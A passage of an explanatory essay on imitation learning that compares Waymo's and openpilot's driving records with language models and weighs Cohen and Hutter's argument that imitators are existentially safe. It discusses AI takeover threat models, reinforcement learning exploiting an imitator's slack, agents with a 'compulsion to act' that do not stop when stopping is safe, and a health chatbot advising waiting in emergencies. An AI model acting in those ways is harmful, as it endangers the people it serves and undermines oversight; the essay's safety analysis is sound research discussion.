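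### Waymo's lower crash rates

Waymo's robotaxis drive without a supervisor in the car, so their crash record measures the driving system more directly. In *Rise of the machines* (July 2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded nonprofit, compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas and years.

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate per mile compared with human drivers |
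|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Waymo car hits the back of another vehicle | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle hits the back of the Waymo car | 40% lower |

Companies have to report even very minor contact involving a driverless car, while human drivers often don't report such contact. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22 percent of crashes met or might have met that standard across the driverless-capable vehicles they studied, including those with a person at the wheel.

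These judgments could be wrong in individual cases. On the other hand, the human figures include only reported crashes, so they leave out some that met the same standard. That would make human drivers look safer than they are and Waymo's advantage look smaller.

The largest reduction in the table is in the type of crash that recurs in the driver-assistance investigations. Other drivers also run into Waymo's cars less often, so Waymo doesn't seem to have achieved this reduction by stopping too abruptly for the drivers behind. However, many rear-end crashes are low-speed bumps in traffic, and the comparison doesn't measure how often a Waymo car fails once an emergency has begun. Its cars may just get into fewer emergencies. The study's main rates are also for police-reportable crashes, which are much more common than fatal ones and are weak evidence about the risk of death.

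Cars with a low overall crash rate can still have a persistent fault in a rare situation. Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 because its cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. It had finished updating the software in November 2025. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Koopman described the same problem from a school district's experience.

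Passing a stopped school bus is usually harmless, but it could kill a child who steps out from behind the bus. This mistake fits the suspicion that policies trained by imitation fail in rare emergencies, but the reason Waymo's cars made it isn't public, and Waymo's system isn't trained purely by imitation.

### Separating the training method from everything else

Waymo (2026) describes a world model that generates camera images and matching lidar data for events its fleet may never have encountered, so engineers don't have to rely on what the cars have recorded. They can change the simulated scene by describing what they want, moving the road users or altering how the car drives. In an earlier study of San Francisco driving, Waymo's researchers found that adding a collision penalty to imitation reduced failures in difficult segments. Neither source establishes how much of the deployed system's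 training is imitation.

Several other differences could explain Waymo's record. Its cars have lidar as well as cameras, so they measure the distance to a stationary vehicle directly. They operate in areas the company has chosen, can get help from a remote human in slow-moving situations, and have no driver who could be drunk or tired. Openpilot works on hundreds of car models, on whatever road the owner takes, with the braking hardware and sometimes the cruise control that the carmaker installed. Comparing the two would mix the effects of these differences with the effect of training.

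To isolate the effect of the training method, a company would have to run two policies in the same cars on the same roads. Suppose one policy had the same death rate as human drivers and the other had half that rate. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each fleet would have to drive roughly 4.2 billion miles, with about 46 deaths under the first policy and about 23 under the second. Police-reportable crashes are far more common. At an assumed rate of two per million miles, the same comparison would take about 23 million miles per fleet, which a large robotaxi company could manage.

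Comparing crash rates between training methods would show which led to fewer crashes overall, but the difference could come entirely from routine driving. To find the failure rate in emergencies, researchers would also need the emergencies in which each policy braked or steered in time, which crash reports leave out by definition. The companies' driving logs should contain many of these, and an outside auditor with access to the logs could count the successes as well as the crashes.

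## How far the driving case applies to other imitators

Language models are also first trained by behavior cloning, with words in place of steering and braking. The objective is to maximize the probability of recorded human text. Some researchers expect this kind of training to keep even very capable systems safe.

### The argument that imitators are about as safe as people

In its general form, the argument is that a system trained only to copy people should do nothing much more dangerous than people do. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a version about the worst case, human extinction. It has three premises:

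1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans with such control would accept human extinction.
3. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

The third premise makes it unlikely that an imitator would take control and let humanity die out, because such an imitator would be a very poor copy of any person. Cohen and Hutter are much more worried about reinforcement-learning agents that plan over the long term, because developers train those to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible.

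Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers six counterarguments. The one closest to driving comes from David Krueger, who argues that in some contexts "do this optimally" might describe the recorded behavior more simply than "do this as a human would," so the imitator might learn to act optimally instead. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit the whole dataset, and that a model that acts like a human in most contexts and like something else in a few would be "curiously cumbersome."

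Driving is a partial counterexample to that reply. The copycat rule of repeating the last action is simpler than human driving, yet it matches what human drivers do at most recorded moments. So an imitator can act like people in most contexts and differently in a few without following a complicated rule. But this shortcut makes a car passive, whereas Krueger was worried about superhuman planning.

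### What a close copy can still do

The driving case mainly challenges the third premise. Developers usually judge how well a system imitates people by an average, but the e/p bound shows that an average guarantees little about rare situations. A system that closely matches people on average could still differ from them where the stakes are highest.

The usual loss also does little to rule out actions that people never take. Suppose an imitator gives such an action a probability of one in a million at each decision. This adds about 0.000001 to the average loss, which nobody would notice. But over a million decisions, the imitator has a 63 percent chance of taking the action at least once.

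An imitator can give much more probability to actions its demonstrator would never take when the situation is unfamiliar. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a good imitator has to give such actions substantial probability, because its data don't rule them out. The paper cites self-driving cars as an example, since they keep meeting new road conditions that even enormous datasets don't cover.

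They are mainly concerned with developers who refine an imitator with reinforcement learning and penalize it for moving too far from the original. They prove that after an unprecedented event, a policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward while staying close to the imitator. How close it can stay depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the reward. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that are still unprecedented, which happens extremely slowly. In an experiment with the language model Mixtral-8x7B, reinforcement learning did exploit the fact that the imitator allows simple behavior, with results they call bad but not catastrophic.

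Hutter and Cohen worked on both papers. The papers are compatible because a pure imitator may be fairly safe and still be a weak restraint on a system that pursues a reward.

Whether other imitators fail in the same way depends on whether they share the five features that cause the driving failures: emergencies are rare in the data, the training loss doesn't weight errors by how much harm they cause, the policy uses its own past behavior as a cue, it has no time to ask for help, and its default action is dangerous.

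### Emergencies in text, and a loss that ignores them

Uneventful moments make up a smaller share of text than of driving logs, because people seldom write down that a trip went as planned. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes this as reporting bias, in which text over-represents unlikely events and under-represents likely ones. For example, *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. A language model's training data therefore includes many fires, overdoses and collisions, often with advice on what to do.

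But an account of a fire differs from a demonstration because it leaves out most of what people saw and did from one second to the next. If developers instead train an agent on recorded actions, such as the commands that system administrators type, emergencies may be as rare in those records as they are in driving.

A test of medical advice suggests that knowledge of emergencies doesn't always lead to the right decision. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 written cases under 16 conditions each. The American Academy of Family Physicians summarizes the results in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Compared with three physicians' ratings on a four-level urgency scale, the service did well on the two middle levels but underestimated the urgency of 52 percent of true emergencies and overestimated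 that of 65 percent of non-urgent cases.

The system did get textbook emergencies right, according to Mount Sinai, where the researchers work. But Digital Health Insights reports that it sometimes described a danger correctly and still advised waiting, including in one case with symptoms of early respiratory failure. Wagner and colleagues found a similar gap between what driving models wrote and what they planned.

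The scale explains part of this pattern, because an emergency can only be rated too low and a non-urgent case only too high. A system that leans toward middle answers will therefore do badly at both ends. OpenAI's models also get a lot of training beyond imitation, so the study doesn't show that copying caused the errors.

The loss in a language model's first stage of training, like a driving policy's, doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If the next word in a dosage instruction is "milligrams" and the model gives it a probability of 50 percent, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss is the same if the next word is "sofa" and the model gives "sofa" and "couch" 50 percent each. Later training can take that harm into account, for example by penalizing dangerous advice, much as collision penalties helped driving policies. But a system trained that way is no longer trained only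 to copy people, so Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't directly cover it.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that acting on predictions can go wrong even if the predictions are perfect. In its example, one box holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so anyone watching can infer the prize's location. An imitator that doesn't know has to pick at random. If it then treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it would the expert's, it becomes certain that it picked the prize, when the chance is one half.

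An invented driving example shows how this can build up. Suppose a road is icy on half of all days, and local drivers know when it is but the car's sensors can't tell. At each moment, the drivers go fast with probability 0.1 on icy days and 0.9 on dry days. The imitator starts with even odds and happens to choose "fast." If it counts that choice as evidence, then

$$P(\text{ice}\mid\text{fast})=\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.9}=0.1$$

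The chance that the imitator chooses "fast" again is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82 percent, and it rises to 89 percent after a second fast choice. The imitator is driving as if it knew the road was dry, although it has learned nothing about the road.

The remedy is to treat the imitator's own actions as interventions, written do(*a*). Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* what the imitator observes afterwards. Then

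$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The first formula is correct when the imitator watches an expert, and the second when it acts itself. The second leaves out the probability that the expert would take the action, so the imitator learns about ice only from the action's consequences, such as a skid.

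Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines, with an expert who knew which one paid best. In two of three 20-round runs, an imitator that counted its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine. When it treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs, though so few runs only illustrate the difference.

In the brake-light example, a policy could drive well by ignoring the misleading cue. Here the imitator lacks something the expert knew, and more recordings of the same kind won't supply it. Ortega and colleagues' training method, like DAgger, needs the expert to say what they would do after the imitator's own choices. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) point out in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* that such an expert is often unavailable.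 The missing knowledge causes little trouble when the imitator's observations reveal it, as a clear view of the ice would.

For a language model, the words it generates are actions and the user's words are observations, but ordinary training on text treats them alike. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found an effect that may be related. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked for a running total, adding one word's number per turn. They then inserted wrong totals into the record of the model's earlier answers. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

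Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of wrong answers in the record rose, and making the models larger didn't fix this. One explanation is that a model trained to continue text continues the pattern of a writer who makes mistakes. Qwen3 models that reason before answering stayed accurate even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models' reinforcement learning, or the removal of earlier reasoning from the record, could explain this.

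### A guarantee for imitators that can ask

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove that an imitator that can consult its demonstrator can keep very unlikely events unlikely. Their imitator starts with a list of possible demonstrator policies and a prior probability for each. At every step, it does the following:

1. It updates the probabilities using the actions the demonstrator has chosen so far.
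2. It keeps a set of leading candidates. A candidate stays in if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the candidates ranked above it.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any candidate in the set gives it.
4. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, it lets the demonstrator choose.

Suppose two candidates remain. One brakes with probability 0.9 and continues with probability 0.1, while the other brakes with probability 0.3 and continues with probability 0.7. The imitator brakes with probability 0.3, continues with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.6.

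If the demonstrator's true policy is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Queries can raise an action's total probability, but to at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's, where θ is the probability of a query. Over a period in which the query probabilities always add up to 0.1 or less, no bad event can become more than about 1.11 (e^0.1) times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator acting.

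The general theorem covers the whole learning process. Let *p* be the probability of a bad event within *t* steps if the demonstrator made every decision, |A| the number of actions and *w* the prior probability of the true policy. The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true policy stays in the set throughout is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\Big(\ln\frac{t^2 s}{27p}-3\ln\ln\big(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\big)\Big)^3},\qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

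The probability that the true policy ever drops out of the set is at most α/*w*. The same *s* also limits querying. The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most *s*, so queries must become rarer, though they may never stop completely.

The theorem doesn't require the environment to reset, but it does need three assumptions. First, the true policy must be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many contexts. Second, α must be well below *w*, whose value developers don't know. Third, an action must have the same effects whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

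The bound shrinks very slowly as *p* does. For two actions and 1,000 steps, with *w* = 0.5 and α = 0.05, *s* is 960,000, and the bound falls below 1 only if *p* is below about 10^−4,280. So the theorem shows that such a guarantee is possible, but the bound is too weak to be useful for realistic risks.

The imitator did much better than this in a toy example, in which it recommended restaurants for a travel agency's fussy clients. It had about half a million candidate policies and made an average of 487 queries in 32,768 steps. Clients needed recommendations in about three eighths of the steps, and the imitator made queries in about 4 percent of those. No client left the agency in any of the 20 runs.

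*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of probabilities with the assumption that an action the mentor considers safe is probably safe in similar situations too. In the worst case, an agent must still keep asking for help at a steady rate or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn, both the agent's added risk and the share of steps on which it asks for help approach zero over time.

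### One second to react

Neither guarantee allows for any delay between asking for help and acting. Suppose a car is traveling at 12 meters per second when a child steps out 15 meters ahead. Braking immediately at 8 meters per second squared stops the car in 9 meters. If the car continues for one second while a person works out what is happening, it has only 3 meters left to brake and hits the child at 9.8 meters per second. A remote helper may take even longer. Plaut and colleagues suggest having a human driver who can take over in emergencies, but human supervisors have often failed to react in time.

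The car could brake whenever the candidates disagree, but Cohen and colleagues' theorem no longer applies once braking replaces the demonstrator's choice. Unnecessary braking can also cause a rear-end crash. If every candidate has learned to keep going, they won't disagree, so nothing will trigger a query to the demonstrator. A simulator can pause until the demonstrator answers, but the guarantee doesn't carry over to a road where the demonstrator is no longer available.

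Slower tasks can meet the timing requirement because waiting does little harm and gives a reviewer time to understand the situation. For example, a sales assistant can hold an email until a colleague has read it, a bank can hold a payment, and a programmer can review a code change before it takes effect.

Stopping is often safe for software agents too. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that explicitly allowing language-model agents to quit made them substantially safer and only slightly less helpful. But most of the agents had a "compulsion to act" and needed specific instructions to overcome it, so an agent may not stop even when stopping is safe. Stopping can also be dangerous. An agent that quits halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable, and telling a patient with respiratory failure to wait is as dangerous as a car failing to stop in an emergency.

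### A warning or a special case

The driving case is a reasonable warning about any system that learns by prediction and that developers judge by average performance. Averages can hide rare failures in other systems too, and those systems can also go wrong by treating their own actions as evidence.

There are also good reasons to treat driving as a special case. Few other tasks leave so little time to react and have such a dangerous default action. Steering is also continuous. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous, but at most polynomially when they are discrete choices such as words.

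How much the warning matters depends on the kind of harm. A driving policy can kill someone by failing to brake once. Taking control of humanity would require a long series of successful actions that no person has ever demonstrated, and mistakes like those in driving would be more likely to ruin such a plan than to complete it. The driving failures are therefore weak evidence against Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about extinction, but better evidence against the broader claim that a system trained to copy people is about as safe as the people it copies, especially in jobs where failing to act can kill.
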